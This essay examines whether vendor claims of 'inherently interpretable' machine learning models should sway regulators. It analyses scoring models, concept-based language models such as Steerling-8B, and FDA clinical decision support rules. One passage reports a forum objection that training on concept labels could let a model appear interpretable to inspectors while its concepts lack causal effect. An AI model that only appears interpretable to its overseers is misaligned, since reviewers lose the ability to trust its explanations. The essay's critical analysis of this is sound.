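# Should regulators accept a vendor's claim that its model is inherently interpretable?

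## What vendors mean by an inherently interpretable model

An inherently interpretable model is a machine learning model meant to be understood from its own computation, without a second method to explain it. Machine learning models are formulas or programs whose numbers a computer has fitted to past examples. Hospitals use them to estimate whether a lesion is cancerous, and lenders use them to estimate whether a borrower will default. Many contain millions of these numbers, combined in so many steps that nobody can follow how an input led to an output. People call such models opaque, or black boxes. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. Some vendors tell regulators and public buyers that their products don't need one, because the model's structure already shows how it reaches its answers.

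There is no agreed test for whether a model is inherently interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, still found no consistent definition, and objected that no one can audit a standard of "we know it when we see it". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, but accepts that no all-purpose definition can exist because what counts as interpretable depends on the field.

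### A model small enough to work by hand

A points score adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives one that a computer learned from the records of biopsy patients. It uses five yes-or-no inputs to estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, and a user can calculate it with only the two tables below. The right-hand column of the first table applies the score to an invented patient, a 67-year-old woman whose lesion is oval with a sharply defined edge.

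| Input | Points if yes | This patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oval shape | −2 | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 0 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 0 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| Score | | −4 |

| Score | −7 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
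| Risk | 6.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 42.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

Her score of −4 corresponds to a risk of 13.8%. Anyone who has followed the sum has run the model and knows that the score is −4 because the sharp edge subtracted five points, the oval shape subtracted two, and her age added three. Finding the risk for a different case takes only another sum. At 55 she would score −7, for a risk of 6.0%. At 67, with an oval lesion whose edge was neither sharp nor spiky, she would score 1, for a risk of 42.4%. Users can look up the risks in the second table instead of calculating them with the standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−(s + b)/m)), where s is the score and b and m are two more fitted numbers.

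### An explanation added afterwards

Suppose the hospital used a large neural network instead, and the network also returned 13.8%. Each layer of a neural network takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. A doctor could not interpret any of the weights individually. To explain the figure, the vendor would add a separate method. LIME, one of the most common, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs for inputs close to this patient's. SHAP calculates how much each input changes the output, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs. For image networks, a saliency map marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

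The doctor might end up with a list on which age raises the risk and a sharp edge lowers it. The list would look much like the points table, but only the table produced the 13.8%. The list is an approximate explanation, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model actually computes.

Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agreed with the original model everywhere, one could throw the original away and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which tenth. Agreement on outputs does not settle the matter either, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, with race among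 the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a stand-in can match COMPAS closely by using race even if COMPAS itself never does. (She does not claim to know that it never does.)

Her argument applies best to stand-ins of this kind. It applies less well to rerunning a network with one input changed, which yields a true but narrow statement about the network itself. Lipton also argues that after-the-fact explanations can be useful even when they reveal no mechanism, since people explain their own decisions this way.

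### The families on sale

Points scores, small decision trees and short rule lists are models that a person can read in full, and no part of them is a neural network. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, attribute the spread of points scores in medicine, criminal justice and finance to their easy arithmetic, which needs no computer. Some points scores involve no machine learning. For example, a panel of experts chose the inputs and points of CHADS2, a well-known score for stroke risk. A decision tree takes a case through a series of yes-or-no questions to an answer, and the path the case follows is the reason for that answer. A rule list is a decision tree in which each question either gives the answer or leads to a single next question. Rudin prints one with three rules that predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior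 offences, and for anyone with more than three.

An additive model replaces the fixed points with curves. Its general form is

g(expected outcome) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K),

where each x is one input, each f is a curve that turns the value of that input into a contribution, β is a constant and g is a fixed rescaling, such as the one that turns a score into a probability. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of a software package, builds the curves out of many small decision trees and adds terms for selected pairs of inputs. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, use a separate small neural network for each curve. Those networks do little harm to readability: each takes a single input, so a graph of its output against that input shows everything it does. Agarwal and colleagues rightly call the graphs an exact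 description of how the model computes a prediction. They add in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their inputs are. When one input is itself the output of an opaque model, the curve is readable and the quantity on its horizontal axis is not.

Prototype networks classify images by comparing them with stored examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, which was trained to identify 200 bird species. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, first turns a photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of number lists. The model then measures the distance from each grid cell to each stored prototype, with ten prototypes per species, and converts each prototype's smallest distance into a similarity score. A weighted sum of these scores gives the result for each species. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow,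 the similarity score was 3.954 for a stored clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow's head. A person can look at the stored image parts, the scores and the weights. But the scores depend on distances between the convolutional network's internal numbers, and that network is as opaque as any other.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named human concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one trained on knee X-rays. It predicts values for ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and derives an arthritis grade from them. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the grade changes. She can read the ten values, but not how ResNet-18, a standard image network, computes them from the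 pixels. A second, smaller neural network turns the values into the grade. Koh and colleagues used a single layer of weights for this last step only in a parallel experiment on birds, where a person could therefore read how much each concept counted.

Some language models now have a concept layer of the same kind. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), neurons that each stand for a named concept feed a final linear layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model whose output is the sum of contributions from concepts and a residual, the part that no concept accounts for. A user can see each concept's name and the size of its contribution. But the concept layer holds 4% of the model's parameters and sits on top of a transformer, the usual neural network for language, which computes how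 strongly each concept is present. Madsen and colleagues expressly do not claim that a human can understand the entire model.

### What the phrase runs together

A vendor who calls any of these models interpretable may mean that its structure is readable, that its explanation is faithful, that a particular person can use the explanation, or that the model is accurate. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

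Readable structure is the easiest to demonstrate, but Lipton distinguished three forms of it. A person can simulate a model if she can use the inputs and the model's numbers to work through every calculation in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, number and calculation has a plain meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if she can understand its training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but Lipton saw no such assurance for deep networks.

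The breast-lesion score passes on simulation and on parts. An additive model with two hundred curves passes on parts but fails on simulation, because nobody could hold the whole model in mind. Ustun and Rudin go further than most on the training procedure, since their algorithm can certify that no other score within the same constraints does better on the training objective. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies Lipton's distinctions to current models and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. That precaution reflects Lipton's warning that a model's family does not guarantee interpretability. A very deep tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readable parts can also mislead. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether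 the other inputs include old age or a weak immune system.

The explanation a points score gives is faithful because it is the calculation itself. In a prototype network or a concept bottleneck model, this is true only from the prototypes or concepts onward. The arithmetic from that point can be exact even if the labels are inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a value labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model's report of how much "sports" contributed would be numerically correct, but a reader would still misunderstand it. This problem is called concept leakage, where a concept's numerical value carries information that its name does not describe.

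How useful an explanation is depends on who is using it. Merry and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose, so a vendor cannot establish usefulness from the model's structure alone. A bank's auditor looking for discrimination and a customer who wants to know how to get the loan next time need different things from the same scorecard. Agarwal and colleagues write that a decision-maker can easily interpret their curves, and give the example of checking one model's behaviour with a doctor. That is a reasonable way to check the medicine, but it gives a buyer little evidence of whether nurses on a night shift could interpret the curves.

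Merry and colleagues note that "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong". The breast-lesion score has an AUC of 0.853 on test data, which means that it ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one about 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues report a second five-input score from the same data with an AUC of 0.859. It gives no points for an oval shape and an extra point for being 45 or over. The 67-year-old scores −1 on it, a risk of 21.9% instead of 13.8%. Both scores are fully readable and both explanations are fully faithful, but the scores give her different risks and differ on whether the shape of her lesion matters. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) make the related argument that a reliable opaque model and a faithful explanation of it do not together justify a claim about the world.

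The effect of a readable structure on accuracy varies by task, so a buyer has to ask for figures on the task at hand. Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth for data with meaningful inputs, and some results support her. On the knee X-rays, the best concept bottleneck models had a slightly lower average error than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On intensive-care deaths, the neural additive model almost matched an unrestricted neural network (0.830 against 0.832, where higher is better). But on bird species, the best bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong, against 17.5% for the standard one, and on Californian house prices the additive model's error was 0.562, against 0.492 for the unrestricted network.

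### What the claim is worth to a vendor

Vendors rarely distinguish between these properties in their sales material. Literal Labs writes in *Explainable AI*, a page promoting models made of learned if-then rules, that "every decision is traceable to a logical rule, with no explanation gap". Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) presents a Guide Labs chat service as "the first inherently interpretable AI platform" and dismisses other models as black boxes or as having "interpretability bolted on post-hoc". Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announces the model behind the service, describes a language model that "can explain every token it produces in three key ways", where a token is a word or part of one. Madsen and colleagues are more careful in the company's technical report, limiting the guarantee to specified questions about what contributed to an output.

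Literal Labs openly uses interpretability as a selling point, promising "a cleaner compliance position" under the European Union's AI Act and data protection law. It names American medical device guidance and SR 11-7, a US supervisory text on banks' models, among the requirements that interpretable models satisfy more easily. If a regulator agrees, the vendor may face lighter conditions than a competitor with an opaque product. A public body that awards marks for explainability in a tender may also give the vendor the contract.

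The vendor may also have to provide less evidence. A buyer who believes that the explanation exactly matches the computation has no reason to ask for tests of faithfulness. The buyer may also ask for less performance validation, which is evidence that outputs are accurate and safe in the intended use. Plant and Guo treat interpretability as evidence of performance in their own demonstration. They asked the chat service to describe a computer scientist and got a description of a man. When they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", they got a gender-neutral description. They concluded that one can be "more confident in this chatbot's ability to support the hiring process", but one reworded description is no evidence of how the system would treat real applicants.

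## Write the claim down as statements that can be tested

Nobody can test the claim "our model is inherently interpretable" until the vendor specifies an output, an explanation and a permitted error. Guide Labs makes an unusually explicit attempt to do this in its June 2026 technical report on Steerling-8B, where Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability by five conditions. The report also gives enough figures for an outsider to see which conditions the model clearly meets and which remain open.

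### The formula

Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens. At each position its transformer produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, and a final output layer converts that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to appear. The explanation splits the logit ℓ of a token y into parts:

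ℓ(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the residual. A concept's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight linking the concept to that token. The activation is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the model detects the concept. If the activation of "Investing" is 0.5 and its weight for the token "stock" is 4, the concept adds 2 to the logit of "stock".

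Only differences between logits affect what the model writes. A concept that added 2 to every token's logit would show a large contribution to each token without changing the output. A vendor should therefore say whether its explanation is about one token's logit or about why the model chose that token over another.

### Five conditions

According to Madsen and colleagues, a model is inherently interpretable only with respect to a particular kind of explanation, a set of changes someone might make to the model or its input, a list of names for the concepts, an error tolerance and a minimum coverage. The breast-lesion score from the previous section is the easiest example to follow, and it meets nearly all five conditions trivially.

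Nativeness requires that the model use the quantities in the explanation to compute its output. The points in the lesion table meet this requirement, but the weights in a LIME explanation don't, because LIME fits them after the model has computed its output.

Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes the change. The predicted and actual changes in the output may differ by at most a tolerance, which Madsen and colleagues write as ξ. According to the lesion table, the score will rise by five if the margin is no longer sharply defined. Redoing the sum gives a rise of exactly five, so ξ is zero.

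Validity requires that the model was trained on changes of this kind. The table would still return a score for a lesion marked as both oval and irregular, but the score would mean little if no training case looked like that. Steerling-8B handles this problem well for words in the prompt. To measure what a word contributed, Guide Labs replaces it with the mask token, which appeared constantly in training. For concepts, the definition limits edits to values within the range that the model normally produces.

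Interpretation requires each variable's name to accurately describe what the variable encodes. Suppose radiologists had recorded spiky margins only for lesions they already suspected. The model would still be correct to add two points for a spiky margin, as a matter of arithmetic, but the input would encode the radiologist's suspicion as well as the shape of the edge. Madsen and colleagues classify concept leakage as a failure to meet this requirement.

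Coverage requires the named quantities to account for at least a stated share, ζ, of the output, and the vendor to report the residual. In the lesion table, the named quantities account for 100% of the score. A vendor who leaves ζ blank has made no coverage claim, because every model meets a minimum of zero.

### Why exact agreement proves little

Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition with a tolerance of zero, and the reason is simple algebra. The model calculates one vector from its named concepts, k, and another from concepts it discovered in training, u. It then defines the residual as whatever is left of the hidden state h:

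ε = h − k − u

The output layer receives the sum k + u + ε. Because that layer is linear, the logit is exactly the sum of the three vectors' contributions, and the contributions of k and u split further into those of individual concepts. If a concept contributes 2 to the logit, doubling its activation must therefore add another 2.

The same algebra would work for an ordinary language model with meaningless concepts. One could choose a thousand random vectors, give them random names, subtract them from the hidden state and call the remainder the residual. The contributions would still sum to the logit, and each would still predict how changing it would affect the logit. An exact sum also doesn't identify one correct list of concepts, because Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concept vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, and many different combinations of them add up to the same total.

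The claim of nativeness is also weaker than it sounds. Adding k, u and ε restores the hidden state h, which Madsen and colleagues note the output layer receives "identically". Until someone edits a concept, the finished model therefore produces the same logits as it would if h went straight to the output layer. The concepts did influence training, because Guide Labs randomly dropped the residual and often substituted the annotated concepts for the model's own predictions. An edit changes the logits only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual would cancel the edit completely.

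The guarantee also does not cover the kind of control that Guide Labs advertises. To steer the model towards a topic, the company adds a concept's vector to the hidden state in earlier layers. The change passes through many nonlinear steps, so the contribution formula does not predict the result. A vendor who reports perfect agreement should say which edits it is referring to, and reviewers should spend most of their time on coverage and interpretation.

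### What the 84% includes

In its February 2026 release, Guide Labs reported that over 84% of token-level contribution came from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 85.1% after the main training run and 87.6% after a further stage. These figures cover the whole module, including 101,196 discovered concepts, which had no names when training began and make up three quarters of its concepts. The figures therefore don't measure the share of each output that named human concepts explain.

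The metric works as follows, where K, U and R are the total contributions of the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual to one logit:

coverage = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)

Guide Labs averages this over predictions on held-out text. The result would be 87.6% whether the named concepts accounted for 77.6% and the discovered ones for 10%, or the reverse. The tables in the technical report give only the combined figure, so they do not show what share of the output comes from the concepts named in advance.

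The discovered concepts deserve separate treatment because Guide Labs trained them to reproduce what the named concepts had failed to explain, which is the hidden state minus the contribution of the correct named concepts. The company named them later by listing the tokens that each concept promotes most and looking for a common theme, according to its paper *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026). Some of the results are quite clear, such as a concept for British spelling and another for broken Unicode characters. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's own numbers, most discovered concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30, against 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. A language model rated the crispness of both groups at about 7 or 8 out of 10. However good these names are, they are post-hoc explanations of the kind that the vendor dismisses in its sales material.

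The way the metric handles positive and negative contributions causes another problem. It sums the contributions in each of the three totals before taking the absolute value, so opposite signs cancel within a total but not between totals. For example, named concepts contributing +40 and −34 count as 6. The invented figures below show the effect.

| | Named | Discovered | Residual | Logit | Coverage | Residual as share of logit |
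| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token A | +6 | +5 | +1.5 | 12.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Token B | +6 | −5 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 88% | 60% |

Both tokens have the same coverage, close to the published average. But for token B, the named and discovered concepts almost cancel, so most of the net total comes from the residual. An average of 87.6% could include many such cases. A reviewer needs to know the signed totals and how often the residual determines which token the model outputs.

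In the original design, which Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the output depended only on named and discovered concepts, with no residual. Removing the residual raises coverage to 100% by construction, but Guide Labs kept it because small trial models trained without it performed clearly worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, they levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual.

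Guide Labs also reported that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, since training a model without a residual is different from removing one later. A buyer could therefore ask the company to run the regulated product without the residual and provide performance figures for that configuration. The explanation would still include discovered concepts, but it would have no unlabelled remainder.

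### Whether the names fit

Guide Labs' other headline figure is an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in held-out text. The model usually ranks passages that contain a concept above those that don't, but it can still produce many false alarms when a concept is rare. A detector with this AUC might catch 90% of the relevant passages and wrongly flag 10% of the others. For a concept that appears in one passage out of 1,000, it would raise more than 100 false alarms for every correct detection.

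The labels are also a weak standard of truth. The validation labels that Madsen and colleagues describe come from an automated annotator. A language model that judged this annotator's labels on new text rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. Guide Labs' AUC also measures whether a concept can be detected, not whether the model uses it. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* makes a similar criticism of probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers, because they can find information that the model does not rely on.

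Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts from across the library, they listed words unusually common in the passages labelled with that concept. Nine annotators saw only these words, proposed a name and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The annotators judged 55% of the lists recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent or noisy. In a second round, eight annotators rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from.

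| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- |
| Guide Labs' concept library, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

This is decent evidence that the library's names suit the word lists. The study covers about one in a thousand concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say that it does not validate each concept individually. A larger gap is that the words came from labelled training text, so the annotators were judging the dictionary and did not examine what makes a concept activate inside the model.

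A separate metric tests the model more directly. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B rates how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes, and the final version of Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5. The same Mistral model had also written the names. More importantly, the tokens that a concept promotes do not show what activates it, so the metric would miss the hidden gender information in the "sports" example.

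Guide Labs was aware of this risk. Madsen and colleagues explain that when a model relies on its own predicted concepts, training can push extra information into them. To limit this, Guide Labs replaced the predictions with annotated labels about half the time during most of the main training run. It then phased out the labels, because none exist when a customer uses the model. In a small trial, phasing them out too early had reduced the match between names and tokens from about 3.7 to 2.6. The match held up in the final model, which is encouraging, but none of these figures directly measures leakage.

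A concept's name may be accurate and still not give users the information they need. In one of the report's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The model advises diversification and warns of "systemic risk". This is the wrong term, because systemic risk threatens the whole financial system, while the main danger of holding a single stock is trouble at that company. The leading concepts for part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These names correctly describe the passage's topic and style, but they don't explain why the model gave that advice or indicate that it used the wrong term.

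### Does training on labels only create the appearance?

A post on the discussion forum GreaterWrong objected to the method behind Guide Labs' release. Its author argued that training a model to match concept labels could make it "appear interpretable" while the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. He or she called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it.

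The objection, taken literally, is wrong about edits at the output layer, where changing a concept's contribution must change the logit. But the model could still score well on measures it was trained to satisfy without using its concepts as their names suggest. The best evidence on this comes from interventions, and the results are mixed.

Madsen and colleagues first tried steering a version of the model that had not been trained with steering. They steered it towards each of 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. Steering scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality, which was better overall. Roughly a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. These results are worse than one would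 expect if a concept's vector reliably controlled how the model processes a topic.

Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to injected concepts, rewarding it for activating them and for producing words associated with them. After this training, the scores rose to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. This is a useful product improvement but poor evidence against the forum objection, because the company had trained the model on the behaviour the test measures. Successful steering also does not show that the model relies on a concept when nobody injects it.

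Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that concept control reduced the share of harmful answers Steerling-8B gave to prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects from 80% to 29%. One method suppressed the concepts that were active in a harmful answer. The other copied the whole activation pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the model. Copying a refusal shows that the activations collectively control the output, but it would work just as well if every concept had the wrong name. The experiment compared concept control with the unmodified model and with a different model trained on 10,000 corrective examples, but not with changes to randomly chosen concepts, which would have shown whether the particular names mattered. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method's reliability.

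Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran an independent test that did include such a control. They gave Steerling-8B 400 medical messages and cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. On the hazardous cases written by a physician, the model caught 47 and missed 85. The researchers then set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to various levels. Their best setting, which switched those concepts off, made the model catch 17 of the cases it had missed but miss 25 it had caught. Switching off random concepts made it catch 26 and miss 29. The difference was not statistically significant.

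This is a bad result for anyone who hopes to correct a model through its named concepts, but it is weaker evidence about whether the names are accurate. Before any steering, Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 31% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. A model that gave fresh random answers, flagging hazards at the same rate as before, would have corrected about 30 cases and broken about 30. The random edits had nearly the same effect. Basu and colleagues also replaced the activations directly, which is not the form of steering that Guide Labs had trained. They describe the concept library as medical, but only about 8% of its concepts are. A fair test would use a task that the model performs well and compare named concepts with random ones of similar strength. Other outside work does not provide such a test. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*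 (2026) diagrams Steerling-8B and calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, but does not test whether its explanations are right.

### The claim sheet

Vendors' wording changes from one document to another, so a reviewer should write down the exact claim before testing it. In its February release, Guide Labs said it could trace text to the training data that "drove the output". Four months later, Madsen and colleagues wrote that the feature retrieves similar passages and that they "do not claim training influence". Their guarantee covers specified questions, not the whole model.

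A vendor should also repeat the measurements on the version it sells, because the published coverage figures come from the model before its final training for conversation. Madsen and colleagues added that stage to the August revision of the report.

The sheet below sets out the concept explanation for Steerling-8B. "Vendor to state" marks information missing from the published figures, which a regulator or buyer should ask the company to provide. The same headings would work for a scorecard or an image model.

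| Heading | Entry for Steerling-8B |
| --- | --- |
| Version | Base model after 1.35 trillion training tokens. Vendor to state the figures for the version on sale. |
| Output | The logit of a token, or a sum of logits over a passage. |
| Explanation | Contributions from up to 32 named and 128 discovered concepts per token, plus a residual. |
| Audience and purpose | Vendor to state. The human study tested whether names fit lists of words, not whether anyone could use the explanation to make a decision. |
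| Changes it predicts | Edits to a concept's contribution at the output layer, with the residual held fixed. Steering through earlier layers is outside the guarantee. |
| Tolerance | Zero for those edits. Vendor to state for any other change it advertises. |
| Coverage | 87.6% on average for named and discovered concepts combined. Vendor to state the share for named concepts alone, the minimum it guarantees, and the signed totals on the buyer's own cases. |
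| Evidence for the names | Human ratings of 34 concepts, and automated ratings of a random sample. Vendor to supply tests of what activates the concepts relevant to the intended use. |
| Left out | How the transformer sets each activation, what the residual contains, which training data caused an output, and whether the output is accurate or safe. |

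## Find out what the claim decides in medical device review

In the United States, a claim of transparency can help exempt a medical product from device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment, from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A product that meets all the conditions can be sold without clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Britain and the European Union have no equivalent exemption, and the claim has much less legal effect there.

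### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance, dated 29 January, on how the agency reads the exemption. Software has to meet all four statutory criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
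3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion disqualifies many of the products that vendors call interpretable. A concept bottleneck model that grades knee X-rays and a prototype network that compares scans with stored examples both analyse medical images, so they are devices however clear their explanations are. The breast-lesion score from the first section is more likely to meet the criterion, because a radiologist looks at the image and the software receives only her findings. FDA counts a radiologist's report as medical information. If a neural network analysed the image and supplied the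 word "oval", the product would be a device.

The lesion score might still fail the third criterion, because FDA does not accept software that provides a specific diagnostic output. But if software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, and it meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include a tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool would stay under FDA oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic data with no established relevance. Replacing an opaque model with a readable one would not change either result.

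### What a clinician has to be able to review

Interpretability is relevant to the fourth criterion. FDA makes four recommendations for meeting it, but developers may use any other approach that enables independent review. The table below compares the recommendations with what a doctor learns from the lesion score's points and risk tables.

| What FDA recommends giving the professional | What the lesion score's own tables supply |
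| --- | --- |
| The intended use, the intended users and the patient population | Nothing |
| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality of data they require | The names of the five inputs |
| A plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies | Nothing |
| Relevant information about this patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected | The points for each input, with no warning about missing ones |

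A model that anyone can work by hand therefore covers only a small part of the list. The first section described two five-input scores, learned from the same records, that gave the same patient risks of 13.8% and 21.9%. A doctor can follow both sums and still not know which to believe. She would also need to know which patients the data came from and how well each score performed on new patients. FDA recommends that developers disclose both.

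One of FDA's examples of failure shows how much disclosure the agency expects. In it, software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses its purpose, its users and a summary of its performance. FDA still classes it as a device, for three reasons. The developer does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record. The doctor cannot find out whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity. The doctor also has no information about which variables most influenced the recommendations.

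In other examples, the recommendation rests on medical evidence, and how the model works hardly matters. One acceptable product lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and flags missing information. A doctor can check the recommendation against the guidelines without knowing how the software found it. A product that ranks depression treatments fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify the studies that best match the patient.

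FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, however readable the model, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. In one example, software applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient and indicates whether to start a particular drug. The product is a device, even though the score might be simple enough to work out on paper. FDA also mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestions, which increases when people have to act urgently.

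FDA changed its wording on time-critical decisions twice in January 2026. On 6 January, it added new wording about them to its discussion of the fourth criterion. An analysis in the National Law Review noted that the agency had also left a reference to them under the third, possibly by oversight. On 29 January, FDA deleted references on two pages, though several of its examples still cite both criteria together. For a vendor, this means an explanation has to be short enough to use in the time available. A set of forty curves may describe an additive model exactly and still be useless to a doctor with two minutes per patient.

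FDA says that in some cases "developers may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. It does not specify the cases, the number of users or a pass mark. Even so, usability testing is the only one of its suggestions that would produce evidence of whether clinicians can review a recommendation, since the others concern what the developer tells them.

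### Documentation counts for more than structure

None of these recommendations requires anyone to inspect the model's computation. FDA wants developers to describe the basis for a recommendation "regardless of the complexity of the software", and it lists machine learning among the approaches a developer might describe. A neural network with thorough documentation could therefore meet the fourth criterion, while a points score could fail it if the developer says nothing about the validation data.

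Two of FDA's remarks concern model structure. The first is the complaint in the mammography example that the doctor cannot see which variables mattered most. An inherently interpretable model has an advantage here, because the list of variables can come directly from its computation. But a vendor could use SHAP to produce a similar list for an opaque model. FDA does not recommend any test of whether such a list is faithful, so the two products would look the same on paper.

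FDA also recommends that software base its recommendations on information whose meaning the intended user can understand independently. This is a more demanding condition for some products that vendors call interpretable. An additive model may fall short if one of its inputs is a "deterioration index" calculated by another company's neural network. A language model may also fall short if it explains its advice through concepts that its developer named only after training. A reviewer applying this recommendation should ask what each displayed quantity measures and what evidence supports that answer.

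### Nobody has to approve the exemption

The developer decides whether its own product is exempt, and FDA describes no step at which anyone confirms that decision. The US health secretary can bring a product back under device law if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This requires notice, a public comment period and a final order, so the process is slow, and it depends on someone noticing the danger. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte told clients in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that the January changes would allow more products to reach the market without FDA review.

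A hospital may therefore be the first outside party to check the developer's reasoning. It should ask for a written answer on each of the four criteria, the labelling that clinicians will see and the results of any usability test. It can then compare these with FDA's examples of products that fail. The hospital also needs performance figures that it can check, because a vendor that wins the exemption partly by claiming transparency also avoids FDA's review of its performance validation, and FDA has therefore not assessed whether the product's recommendations are accurate.

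### When the software is a device

Once software counts as a device, the developer can no longer use transparency to avoid review. Most developers then have to show FDA that the product is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A readable model may make some of this evidence easier to produce, but the developer still has to produce it.

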